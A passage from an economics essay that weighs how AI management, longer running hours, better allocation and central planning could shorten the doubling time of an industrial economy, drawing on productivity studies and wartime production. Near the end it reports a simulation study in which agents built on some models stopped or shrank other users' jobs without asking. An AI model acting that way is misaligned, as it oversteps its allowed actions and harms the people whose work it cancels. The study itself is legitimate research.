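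It is also the largest step and the hardest to interpret. If it consisted only of lost time, plants on an emergency footing would be productive for about three-fifths of the week, but some of it may be night work on building sites. The Census survey covers only manufacturing and publishing, so Binder uses different data for other industries, including statistics on employees' hours that give a working week of 40 hours in construction and 46 in mining. These figures may suit construction, where one shift a day is common, but a mine with three shifts runs for much longer than any one miner works, so the theoretical limit probably overstates how much more a mine could produce.

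Even if AI direction accounted for the entire last step, it would shorten the doubling time from 0.88 years to 0.55, a factor of 1.6. Demand and running at night together contribute a factor of about 1.4. Longer running could therefore halve the doubling time only if plants ran almost without stopping. A halving is the lower end of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

### Time lost on individual machines

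Engineers measure lost production with overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), which compares what a machine produces with what it could have produced in its scheduled time. *An Adaptive Learning Approach to Multivariate Time Forecasting in Industrial Processes* (2024) gives the usual formula, in which speed goes by the name of performance:

**OEE = availability × speed × quality**

Suppose a factory schedules a machine for 100 hours. Breakdowns and tool changes take 20 hours, so availability is 80%. In the remaining 80 hours, slow running and frequent jams limit output to what the machine could make in 60 hours at full pace, so speed is 75%. If 5% of the parts are defective, quality is 95%. Multiplying the three gives an overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) of 57%. Nights and weekends when the factory is closed do not lower OEE, because the machine is not scheduled to run then.

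An OEE of 57% would be ordinary. *Identification of maintenance improvement potential using OEE assessment* (Ylipää et al., 2017) reports an average of 51.5%, based on figures from 98 Swedish companies for 2006 to 2012. Earlier studies cited in *Handling of production disturbances in the manufacturing industry* found averages between 40 and 60%, so there was little sign of improvement over more than a decade. The usual upper benchmark comes from the Japanese engineer Seiichi Nakajima, who held that good maintenance practice could raise a company's OEE from 50% or less to 85% or more.

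Going from 51.5% to 85% would raise a machine's output by a factor of 1.65. The last step in Binder's table already assumes that machines never stop, so multiplying it by this gain would count the same lost hours twice. The Swedish figures make that step more believable, since machines commonly lose close to half of their potential output even when the factory is open.

How much of the loss AI could recover depends on its causes. In the Swedish data, the largest losses came from operational efficiency, which roughly corresponds to speed in the formula. An AI that watches every machine all the time seems well suited to reducing small stops and slow running, since each instance is too brief for a manager to investigate. Some losses probably persist because removing them isn't worth the cost. A company that already makes as much as it can sell gains little from a machine that jams less often,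 but the same repair would be worth making in an economy where every extra machine had a use.

A higher OEE also doesn't guarantee more output. Suppose parts pass through three machines that can handle 100, 60 and 90 an hour, so the line makes 60 an hour. Speeding up the first machine only lengthens the queue in front of the second, but raising the second to 80 an hour increases the line's output by a third. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) lists this among the limitations of OEE, which measures how well a machine runs but ignores queues and the machine's effect on the rest of the system.

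The average improvement across all machines is therefore a poor guide to how much more a factory could produce. If AI direction improved only the slowest machine, output could rise a good deal while average OEE barely changed, until another machine became the slowest. For the same reason, output can depend on which broken machine is repaired first. Gopalakrishnan and Skoogh, in *Machine criticality based maintenance prioritization*, look for productivity gains from this choice by studying how manufacturers judge which machines are critical and whether they prioritise repairs accordingly.

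### Plants that already run day and night

Weighted by the capital each plant holds, average running time in American manufacturing between 1974 and the early 2000s was roughly 80 to 120 hours a week, which leaves room for an increase of 40 to 110%. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2011) report in *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization* that the average workweek of capital is as low as 55 hours by some measures, which would suggest that running hours could triple. But those measures average over plants, so they give a small furniture workshop the same weight as an oil refinery.

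The weighted average is higher because owners of expensive equipment already try hard to keep it running. Paying a night shift costs little compared with leaving a refinery idle, whereas in a clothing factory wages matter more than the cost of the sewing machines. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro found that petroleum plants ran for about 120 to 160 hours a week, primary metals plants for 100 to 140, machinery plants for 70 to 100, and clothing factories for 40 to 80.

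How long a plant runs depends on its technology as well as on cost. *Factor Utilization and Margins for Adjusting Output* (Mattey and Strongin, 1997) distinguishes continuous processing, such as blast furnaces, where stopping and restarting is very expensive, from assembly, such as car plants, where workers can switch off the line and go home. It uses 16,812 survey responses from American plants between 1979 and 1988 to compare industries that would run almost around the clock at full capacity with those whose working hours varied most.

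| Share of plants | Continuous processing | Variable hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open seven days a week | 84% | 5% |
| Three shifts a day | 90% | 32% |
| Open every week of the quarter | 83% | 50% |

A steelworks or refinery that already runs around the clock can't gain from an added night shift. When such plants produce less than they could, it is usually because less material is flowing through them. Mattey and Strongin found that differences in labour and working hours explained 37% of the variation in capacity use among continuous processors, compared with 68% among plants with variable hours. They attribute much of the remainder to the flow of materials. AI direction might still raise that flow or reduce waste by controlling the process more closely.

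Chip factories also run around the clock, and their output depends on keeping the slowest machines working and spoiling fewer wafers. Power stations stand ready at all hours but generate only what customers use. Binder puts American utilities at 140 effective hours a week and 73% of capacity. Factories that ran all night would use some of the spare capacity, so utilities could produce more without changing anything themselves.

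In the steel-and-machine economy, if the steelworks already runs continuously and only the machine builders double their hours, the growth rate rises from 0.57 to 0.70, well short of the 1.23 that would follow if both could double. The builders need twice as much steel to use the extra hours, and getting it requires building more steelworks. In Binder's fast-growing economy, construction and machinery together make up more than a third of output, and both have many unused hours. The gain from longer running is therefore larger than one would expect from the record of refineries and steelworks, though expansion would still depend on building more of the plants that already run continuously.

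### Wear

Machines that run longer may wear out sooner. The growth rates in Binder's table leave out this extra wear, because the official depreciation figures depend on the age at which companies retire their equipment, however many hours it has run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at the emergency level and 0.09 at the theoretical limit. At that limit the economy would double in 0.54 years instead of 0.50. The effect is small because, in an economy that doubles every year or so, much less output goes to replacing machines than to adding new ones.

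Official depreciation figures may overstate wear, since companies often retire working equipment when something better becomes available. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so no equipment in it would become obsolete. If AI kept improving the designs, owners would again have a reason to scrap working machines early, but only when a replacement's extra output justified its cost.

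## Bringing average plants up to the standard of the best

Plants in the same industry differ widely in how much they get from their workers, machines and materials. If AI ran every plant as well as people run the best ones, average output would rise without any new inventions. Davidson and Hadshar use the differences between firms to justify a threefold gain. Binder starts from similar statistics and estimates a gain of about 12%, only half of which would do much for growth.

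### How economists measure the gap

Productivity dispersion is the spread in productivity among businesses in the same industry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, American statisticians divide each plant's revenue, adjusted for price changes, by its inputs. They take the logarithm of the result, subtract the industry average and compare plants at different ranks. A plant at the 90th percentile is more productive than 90% of the plants in its industry. A gap of 0.5 on this logarithmic scale means that one plant is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as productive as another.

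The size of the gap depends heavily on which inputs the productivity measure includes. Output per hour includes only labour, while total factor productivity includes every input, weighted by its share of costs. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021) averaged both measures over 86 manufacturing industries from 1997 to 2016.

| Plants compared | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
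|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile with 25th | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 90th percentile with 10th | 5.9 times | 2.9 times |

The gap has stayed wide since. In 2021, plants at the 75th percentile produced 2.6 times as much per hour as those at the 25th, and 1.7 times as much from the same inputs. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports a narrower spread in earlier American data, with plants at the 90th percentile making 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as those at the 10th. In China and India, that 90th-to-10th ratio was above five.

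Output per hour varies more between plants than total factor productivity does, partly because some plants have more equipment than others. Suppose two factories each produce $10 million worth of boxes a year. One has 20 workers and $8 million of machinery, and the other has 50 workers and $4 million of machinery. The first produces 2.5 times as much per worker but only half as much per dollar of machinery. It looks better when measured by output per hour, even though the second would be the better choice if labour were cheap enough. Total factor productivity corrects for this by counting machinery as an input.

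Both measures use revenue, because surveys seldom record physical quantities. A plant that charges more for the same product therefore looks more productive. Beverage makers have one of the widest spreads and makers of vehicle bodies and trailers one of the narrowest, perhaps partly because the beverage industry includes both bottled water and spirits. But Syverson points out that efficient plants tend to charge lower prices, so physical productivity varies even more than productivity measured by revenue.

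Errors in the data widen the gap too. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, found substantially more spread in what American plants originally reported than in the cleaned version that researchers commonly use. Some plants may also reach the top only in a good year. In studies that Syverson cites, a plant keeps about 60 to 80% of its productivity lead from one year to the next. At 70%, about a third of the lead would remain after three years.

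### The source of the threefold figure

Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three comes from a range of 1.7 to 3.7 for firms two standard deviations above the average, roughly the best in 44. They base the range on Syverson's survey, a McKinsey report on American labour productivity, and a paper by government statisticians and academics, later published as *Chaos Before Order* (Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, 2022).

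The top of the range seems to be for output per hour and the bottom for total factor productivity. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, the 75th and 25th percentiles lie 1.35 standard deviations apart, and the 90th and 10th lie 2.56 apart. The ratio of 2.4 in output per hour between the 75th and 25th percentiles then implies a ratio of 3.7 for two standard deviations, which matches the top of the range. Syverson's ratio of 1.92 in total factor productivity between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies 1.7, which matches the bottom.

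The data that give 3.7 for output per hour give only 2.2 for total factor productivity. Neither set of plant data therefore supports a threefold lead when all inputs are counted. The threefold figure mostly describes output per worker, and part of that lead comes from extra machinery, as with the box factories.

### How much of the gap comes from management

A plant may be near the top because of its managers, its products or its luck. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, using a survey of about 32,000 American plants. The 16 questions covered how managers monitored production, set targets and rewarded staff, including how often they checked performance indicators and whether they promoted people on merit. The researchers used the answers to score each plant from 0 to 1. About 18% of plants scored at least 0.75,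 and 27% scored below 0.5.

Plants that scored one standard deviation higher produced, on average, 21% more per worker. After the researchers allowed for capital per worker, plant size, education and industry, the difference shrank to about 8%. It was about 5% when they followed the same plants from 2005 to 2010, and 4% when they compared plants belonging to the same firm. Errors in the scores may explain some of this shrinkage, because they have a larger effect on narrow comparisons. But the drop from 21% to 8% suggests that well-managed plants also have other advantages, including more machinery.

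Bloom and colleagues then found that the gap in management between the 10th and 90th percentiles accounted for 18% of the corresponding gap in total factor productivity. Spending on research and development accounted for 17%, workers' skills for 11% and information technology for 8%. These factors overlap, so together they account for about 33%.

The four factors may explain more of the real gap in productivity than of the measured one. Bloom and colleagues cite estimates that half of the measured variation is error, and conclude that the factors account for about two-thirds of the rest. Their management scores also contain errors, which make management look less important than it is. At about 500 plants, two people filled in the survey independently, and their disagreements implied that 45% of the variation in scores was noise. But the researchers don't claim that good management caused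 the higher productivity. A plant with a popular product may simply have more money to spend on good systems.

Good practice often fails to spread even within one company. Bloom and colleagues found that 42% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. They also cite an older study of 40 operating units in the food division of a large American company, where the best unit had twice the total factor productivity of the worst. An AI that ran all 40 could use the same knowledge in each, though plants in different industries and places may need different practices. The share of variation within firms fell to 19% once the researchers allowed for industry and location.

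### Binder's estimate

Binder uses the 2019 version of the same study to estimate what AI could gain by managing every plant well and rebuilding its equipment to the best existing standard. The calculation starts from a logarithmic gap of about 0.8 in total factor productivity between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles. This is narrower than the gap of 1.08 that corresponds to the ratio of 2.9 in the earlier table, because it gives more weight to large plants, which vary less than small ones.

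If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 implies a standard deviation of 0.31. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median plant. The average is also above the median, because a few very productive plants pull it up, and for this kind of distribution the difference is half the square of the standard deviation:

**gap between the average and the 90th percentile = (1.28 × 0.31) − (0.31² ÷ 2) = 0.35**

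A gap of 0.35 means that the plant at the 90th percentile is 1.42 times as productive as the average. In the main text Binder puts its lead at roughly 50%, which is closer to its lead over the median plant. Binder then keeps only the third of the gap that management, research, technology and education account for:

**gain = e^(0.33 × 0.35) = 1.12**

Binder attributes the other two-thirds to pricing, location and measurement noise. Location probably plays a small part, at least at the level of states. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plant's state, size and age each explained less than 1% of the variation in total factor productivity within industries. If AI closed only the part of the gap that Bloom and colleagues trace to management, the gain would be about 6.5% instead of 12%.

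Binder assumes a gain of 10% in every sector outside manufacturing, based on similar gaps in research on individual sectors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* cover only one other sector, retail, and only its output per hour. The figure for construction, which would make up about a fifth of Binder's fast-growing economy, is therefore much less certain than the figures for factories.

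The effect on growth depends on how much of the better plants' advantage comes from saving every input, including machinery, and how much comes from saving only labour. No one has directly measured this mix for differences between plants, so Binder takes a half-and-half split from research on how technology changes over time. With that split, half of a 12% gain comes from getting about 6% more from every input.

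In the steel-and-machine economy from the previous section, for example, getting 6% more from every input raises the growth rate by about 12%, because each machine produces more and each new machine takes less steel to build. Labour is free in that economy, so saving it doesn't affect growth.

| What a 12% productivity gain saves | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
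| Half labour only, half all inputs | 0.63 | 1.1 years |
| All inputs | 0.71 | 1.0 years |

In Binder's full model, robots and computers cost something, so saving labour helps a little. The result is similar. Growth rises modestly, mostly because of the half that saves every input.

Even this estimate may count some of the gain from longer running hours twice. The statistics count all of a plant's machinery as capital, however many hours it runs, so a plant with a night shift can look more productive than one without, even if its managers are no better. Binder adds the management gain to an economy where plants already run day and night.

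### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Surveys can't establish whether better management raises output, because the best-managed plants also differ in other ways. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested the effect of management with an experiment on large Indian textile firms. They offered free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. The experiment covered 17 firms from 2008 to 2011, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*.

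Consultants examined the control plants and recommended improvements. At the other plants, they also helped managers carry out the recommendations. According to Innovation Growth Lab, this extra help cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and raised output by 9.4% and productivity by 16.6%.

The last two figures differ because productivity also rises when a mill uses fewer inputs. Extra output accounted for about 9 percentage points of the gain, and savings such as smaller inventories accounted for the remaining 7 or so. If the mills kept the same looms, better management got about 9% more out of them. That is close to Binder's figures, although the experiment measured real improvements at a few mills and Binder's estimate comes from differences between thousands of plants.

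The mills had not adopted these practices on their own, although the consulting raised annual profits by about $325,000 and would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. But firms that received only the recommendations typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. Managers might also fail to adopt such practices if AI only advised them, but an AI that ran the plant could introduce them itself.

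Within three years the firms that received the extra help had also opened more plants. Limits on managers' time appeared to have kept well-run firms from taking business from badly run ones, and AI could remove those limits. But opening another plant adds machines without raising the output of each.

A gain of 17% is small compared with the productivity differences between Indian plants. Where a plant at the 90th percentile is five times as productive as one at the 10th, a 17% gain closes about a tenth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. More time or better managers might close much more of it. The same methods would probably achieve less in the United States, where plants already differ much less in productivity.

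### From a factor of three to 6%

The two estimates differ mostly because they rest on different interpretations of the same kind of data. The table shows how changing one or two assumptions at a time leads from the top of Davidson and Hadshar's range to Binder's result.

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, two standard deviations above the median plant | 3.7 times |
| Total factor productivity instead of output per hour | 2.2 times |
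| More weight for large plants, and a comparison with the average instead of the median | 1.8 times |
| The 90th percentile as the target | 1.4 times |
| Only the third of the gap linked to the four factors | 1.12 times |
| Only the half that saves every input | 1.06 times |

Changing the measure has the largest effect and is the easiest change to justify, because extra machinery raises a plant's output per hour even if the plant is run no better. Large plants should also get more weight, because they hold more of the machinery that AI would run.

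The later steps are more open to dispute. AI might well aim higher than the 90th percentile, and the unexplained two-thirds of the gap probably includes some good management that the survey missed. A more generous calculation, which keeps the target of two standard deviations but treats only half of the variance as error, gives a gain of 1.5 times. If half of this gain saved every input and the rest saved only labour, the doubling time in the steel-and-machine economy would fall from 15 months to 10.

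If the full productivity gain applied to every input, the doubling time would fall to 7 months, about half the original. That would require making each new machine with a third less steel. Better management might reduce waste, but it could hardly save that much steel without changing the machine's design.

### Whether AI could outdo the best plants

A superhuman manager could exceed the standard of today's best plants. Some plants already seem far ahead of the 90th percentile. Cunningham and colleagues found that plants at the 99th percentile had 2.4 times the total factor productivity of those at the 90th. A bell curve fitted to the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles would put that ratio at only about 1.6. The gap at the top also widened between 1997 and 2016.

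The best plants may show how much better a factory can be, but reporting errors and unusual prices also matter most at the extremes. A plant that makes a patented drug can earn a lot from few inputs even if its machines often stand idle, and copying its methods would not help a steelworks make more steel.

Other plants may be ahead because they have tried something new. In high-tech industries, Cunningham and colleagues found that a surge of new plants tended to widen the productivity gap over the next two years while productivity growth slowed. The gap then narrowed and growth picked up. This fits the idea that many businesses experiment, then the successful ones expand and the others close. AI could speed this up by copying a successful method to every plant as soon as one plant had proved it. The best practice would then keep improving, so the gains would continue after today's gap had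 closed.

Existing machines still limit the gains from better management alone. The Swedish machines in the previous section produced on average 51.5% of what they could have made in their scheduled time. Without any stoppages, slow running or defects, their output would rise by a factor of 1.9. At a plant that already reaches the benchmark of 85%, output would rise by a factor of less than 1.2. To triple its output, a typical machine of this kind would therefore have to run for longer, which is a separate gain, or faster than its rated speed, which usually means changing the machine or the process.

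There is even less room to save on materials. If a mill turns 95 of every 100 tons of metal into good products, perfect management can raise the yield by only about 5%. Binder's central estimate assumes about 6% more product from the same materials. To match the overall estimate, this mill would need larger savings on machinery or labour, so the limit on materials doesn't by itself make that estimate too high.

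These limits are looser where people rather than machines set the pace. A crane on a building site may stand idle because the concrete has not arrived. Even the best-run sites may get far less from their equipment than they could, so Binder's assumed 10% could be much too low for construction. Even if construction gained a lot, the machine-paced industries that supply its steel and cement would stay close to their present limits.

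## Planning and coordination across firms and supply chains

Even a well-managed machine shop can't produce anything if its steel hasn't arrived. The output of a stock of machines depends partly on things no single plant controls, such as which firms get new equipment, how much material is stored between them, and whether suppliers expand as fast as their customers. Prices, contracts and banks now determine most of this, and AI could improve on them only to the extent that they work badly.

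### Machines in the wrong place

Economists call it misallocation when equipment or workers would produce more at a different firm. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) describes two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply, perhaps from a state-owned bank, while the other pays high interest to informal lenders. The first firm keeps buying machines even when each new one adds little output, while the second can't afford machines that would add much more.

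Suppose the two firms have 100 machines between them, and each firm's output is ten times the square root of its number of machines, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If the connected firm has 90 machines and the other has 10, they produce 94.9 and 31.6 units, or 126.5 in total. With 50 machines each, they would produce 141.4. Reallocating the machines raises output by 12% without any improvement in either firm's management or methods.

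Nobody can observe directly what one more machine would add at each of thousands of firms. Hsieh and Klenow infer it from revenue productivity, which is a firm's physical productivity multiplied by its price. In their model, a productive firm that can expand freely does so until its falling price brings its revenue productivity down to the industry's common level. If a firm's revenue productivity stays high, something must be keeping the firm too small. When the logarithms of physical and revenue productivity follow bell curves, the loss to the industry is:

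**loss in log productivity = (σ ÷ 2) × variance of log revenue productivity**

Here σ measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products. If σ is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the loss is 0.375, and removing it would raise output by 45%.

Hsieh and Klenow applied the method to surveys of more than 100,000 Chinese firms and about 40,000 Indian plants. They calculated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if both countries allocated capital and labour as well as the United States did. Perfect allocation within each industry could double productivity, according to a set of their slides. They chose the American benchmark because data errors and features missing from the model create apparent gaps even in a comparatively undistorted economy.

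Estimates of the gains from better management use much the same data, but they attribute a plant's high revenue productivity to good practices that others could copy. Hsieh and Klenow's model attributes it to the plant having too few machines. Both explanations may hold for part of the productivity gap between plants, but adding the two gains together would count some of that gap twice.

The formula also treats every reporting error as misallocation. If errors make up 0.09 of the variance of 0.25 in the example, the true gain is 27% instead of 45%. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, estimated the size of these errors from how plants grow. When errors overstate how much a plant gets from its inputs, its recorded revenue responds less as it adds inputs. Their correction reduced the potential gains by 20% in India and by 60% in the United States. Some of the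 remaining gains may be unattainable, because better allocation could not close gaps caused by transport and adjustment costs, according to a Stone Centre article on the work.

Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, examined markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, in the United States. A firm with a high markup sells less than it would at a price near cost, so it ends up with too little equipment. They estimate that removing this misallocation would raise productivity across the economy by about 15%, compared with a famous 1954 estimate of 0.1%. They warn that the data are imperfect and that they had to fill many gaps.

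A single planner would have no reason to charge markups between its own factories, so it could in principle capture this gain. AI that advised separate companies would leave the markups in place and might help the companies raise them. The 15% figure also covers the whole economy, including consumer industries that would nearly disappear if all output went into expansion.

### What a one-time gain does to growth

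Better allocation raises output only once, but where output is used to build new machines, the gain shortens the doubling time for as long as the better allocation lasts.

The table uses the earlier example, in which capital of 100 produces 50 a year, loses 10 to wear, and all output is reinvested. The 6% row shows how much of a 15% gain would remain if measurement errors had inflated it as much as Bils and colleagues found for American plants.

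| Extra output from the same capital | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 6% | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 15% | 0.48 | 1.5 years |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.2 years |

A gain of 40%, in the middle of the range for China, would matter a good deal, but for an economy that starts from American methods, the evidence supports a gain closer to the 6% or 15% row. Hsieh and Klenow add that output would rise roughly twice as much if firms responded to higher productivity by accumulating more capital. The table already counts that response, because the growth it shows consists of capital accumulation.

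Reallocation has been slow in the past. China may have gained about 2% a year in productivity from it between 1998 and 2005, and at that pace a 15% gain takes seven years. An economy that doubles every year could reallocate much faster without moving any installed machines. At least half of its equipment would be less than a year old at each year's end, so placing new machines where they are most productive would quickly correct the overall allocation.

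Common ownership doesn't guarantee that equipment goes where it yields most. Much of the variation in value added per unit of capital in American manufacturing lies within firms (Klenow 2022), so managers who could move equipment between their own plants have apparently not evened out its yield. Some may lack the information to do so, which AI could supply, but others may be deterred by the cost of moving equipment, and part of the variation is probably measurement error.

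### Stocks, queues and suppliers

Materials waiting between plants are capital too. If a factory uses 100 tons of steel a week and each ton spends eight weeks in yards and warehouses, 800 tons are idle at any time. Halving the wait frees 400 tons once, and in a growing economy it also reduces the steel needed each year to expand stocks in line with output. In the steel-and-machine economy described earlier, which doubles in 1.2 years, keeping two months' supply of steel in stock would lower the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.53 and lengthen the doubling time by about a month.

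Companies hold stocks because without them one supplier's breakdown would stop all its customers. Unpredictability also causes queues. In the simplest queue model, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is four times the average job length when the machine is busy 80% of the time, and nineteen times when it is busy 95% of the time. If each job arrived just as the machine became free, the machine could run continuously and no job would wait. A planner that saw every order and predicted breakdowns could achieve part of this. Much of the benefit would be a reduction in machines' idle time, which the estimates for longer running hours already include.

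Keeping suppliers in proportion matters more. With too few steelmakers and too many machine builders, the growth rate in the same example was only 0.1. Markets correct the shortage by raising the price of steel, which gives steelmakers a reason to build, but the new capacity arrives late. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found that spending on buildings in the American aircraft industry during the Second World War took about nine months to produce usable floor space.

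In an economy that doubles every year, demand grows by 68% in nine months. If a steel mill takes nine months to build, one sized for today's demand will be able to meet only about three-fifths of demand when it opens. A steelmaker who builds for the future demand loses money if customers fail to expand. A planner that knew everyone's expansion plans could order the right amount in advance, and the advantage of this over relying on current prices grows as the economy speeds up. Long-term contracts would give separate firms some of the same assurance.

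### Aircraft and ships in the Second World War

The American war effort is a partial test of central direction. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them, yet it built twice as many in 1944 alone. Government agencies decided what to buy, coordinated production and monitored progress, while private firms ran most of the work inside the plants.

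Ilzetzki used monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants to study how they raised output. From January 1942, hours worked and floor space in use each grew by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced grew by a factor of 3.5. He estimates that total factor productivity rose 35%, or roughly 250% if heavier aircraft count for more. Longer operating hours do not explain the rise, because plants used 52% of their possible hours at the end of 1942 and less after that. Floor space does not include machinery, but his results for individual plants barely changed when he accounted for investment in equipment.

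Productive plants also attracted more orders, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, bomber plants received more orders regardless of their efficiency. An extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that started the war closer to full use of their equipment gained about twice as much total factor productivity as the others.

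Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand. By its end, nearly half of the plants used some form of mass production. They arranged equipment in the order of the work and balanced the lines that fed final assembly so that each delivered the right number of parts. They also moved some work to smaller plants, whose share of the hours spent building a typical aircraft rose from 10% to 30%.

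AI might make coordination gains like these, which require a lot of work from managers. In a post-war study that Ilzetzki quotes, many executives considered subcontracting more trouble than it was worth. AI that could schedule thousands of parts and inspect suppliers' work might take over much of that work. But an industry can switch from handwork to assembly lines only once, and most large manufacturers did so long ago.

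The production of Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, is another famous case of fast improvement. Economists long treated it as an example of workers learning through repetition. Ilzetzki cites Peter Thompson (2001), who showed that added capital explains a large part of the shipyards' productivity growth. Gains from added capital raise output per worker, so they are weak evidence about doubling times.

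Contracts and product choice also seem to have raised German aircraft production. Scherner and Streb (2017) studied the audit reports of six firms and traced the rise in output after 1941 to earlier decisions, though armaments minister Albert Speer usually gets the credit. In 1937 the government replaced contracts that repaid a producer's costs with fixed-price contracts, and in 1938 it made producers concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Output then grew steadily as firms gained experience and added resources.

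Manufacturing as a whole did much worse than the aircraft lines. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, a total loss of about 18%. Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recalls Field's comparison with Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A, when the company's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927.

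Shortages did further damage. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) describes an economy in which producers hoarded materials and production kept stopping and starting. Field also argues that efficiency ranked low among the government's priorities.

Both findings can be true, because a plant may improve every month on one bomber and then have to start learning again with the next. The size of the overall fall in productivity is less certain, because it depends on how much each bomber was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, but no market could show whether it was worth three times as much. Field relies more on the fall of 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, because he regards both as peacetime years.

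An economy that switched to making machines would face a similar disruption at the start. AI might shorten it by planning new production lines in advance, and firms that could trust delivery dates would have less reason to hoard supplies. The war record doesn't show how large these savings would be, because planners in the 1940s lacked the data and the means to try this.

### Whether a planner could do better than markets

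Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is never in one place. A foreman may know that a certain lathe loses accuracy on cold mornings, but no statistical office will have that information. Prices let people use each other's knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know why.

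Sensors and AI would weaken this objection. In an automated factory, the system that runs the lathe would record the loss of accuracy and could pass it on in full. Such systems could also share information that prices convey poorly, such as a supplier's plan to open a new production line for bearings in March. A high price for bearings shows only that they are scarce.

But sensors record only what a plant has done, and a planner also needs to know what it could do. In 1940 nobody knew what aircraft plants could do, so Nathan and Kuznets underestimated the industry. Manufacturers found better methods when heavy demand gave them a reason to look. An AI planner could order experiments, but it would need some substitute for the competition that pushes firms to look for better methods.

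Getting honest reports is a separate difficulty. If a plant's share of steel depends on what it says it needs, its managers have a reason to exaggerate, and so would AI managers working for different owners. Direct access to each plant's machines would help, but companies might refuse it to protect their secrets.

Then there is the calculation itself. Binder's table of the American economy has 398 industries, while a working plan must distinguish individual parts, places and dates. The standard method for solving a set of linear equations takes about two-thirds of the cube of their number in steps. On a computer that performs a quadrillion steps a second, the plan would take:

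| Products in the plan | Time to solve |
|---|---|
| 398 | far less than a second |
| 1 million | 11 minutes |
| 100 million | 21 years |

Most products need only a few inputs, so the table for a real plan is nearly empty and faster methods apply. But many real decisions are all-or-nothing, which makes planning harder. A company can't build a third of a blast furnace, for example, and a hundred such yes-or-no choices allow about 10³⁰ combinations. No known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. However, a planner only needs a better plan than the market produces, and AI models that quickly identify promising plans could narrow the search.

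AI would also improve markets. If it managed every company, firms could forecast better, negotiate in seconds and write more detailed contracts while still trading at market prices. A planner would have to outperform those markets rather than today's, so its extra gain could be much smaller than the estimated losses from misallocation today.

### How AI agents share resources

Companies already use AI for routing and scheduling, but an automated supply chain might need many AI agents to agree on who gets what. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios, with either one coordinator for all the users or a separate agent for each. In the task closest to allocating industrial equipment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models in the study,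 when separate agents could send each other messages.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software releases | share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents built on some other models often stopped or shrank each other's jobs without asking. The coordinator still lost about a third of the possible value, even though the problem was tiny by industrial standards.

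The clinic results bear on Hayek's argument. Facts about some patients arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clearer booking instructions raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the computing task, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value also brought teams of four and eight users above the coordinator.

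Since a few added instructions had such large effects, much of the failure seems to come from how people set up the teams, which factory owners could fix with little effort. But each task needed its own remedy, which the researchers found after seeing what went wrong. The agents also had no prices, payments or binding contracts, so the experiments compare a coordinator with unpaid negotiation and don't show whether planning works better than markets.

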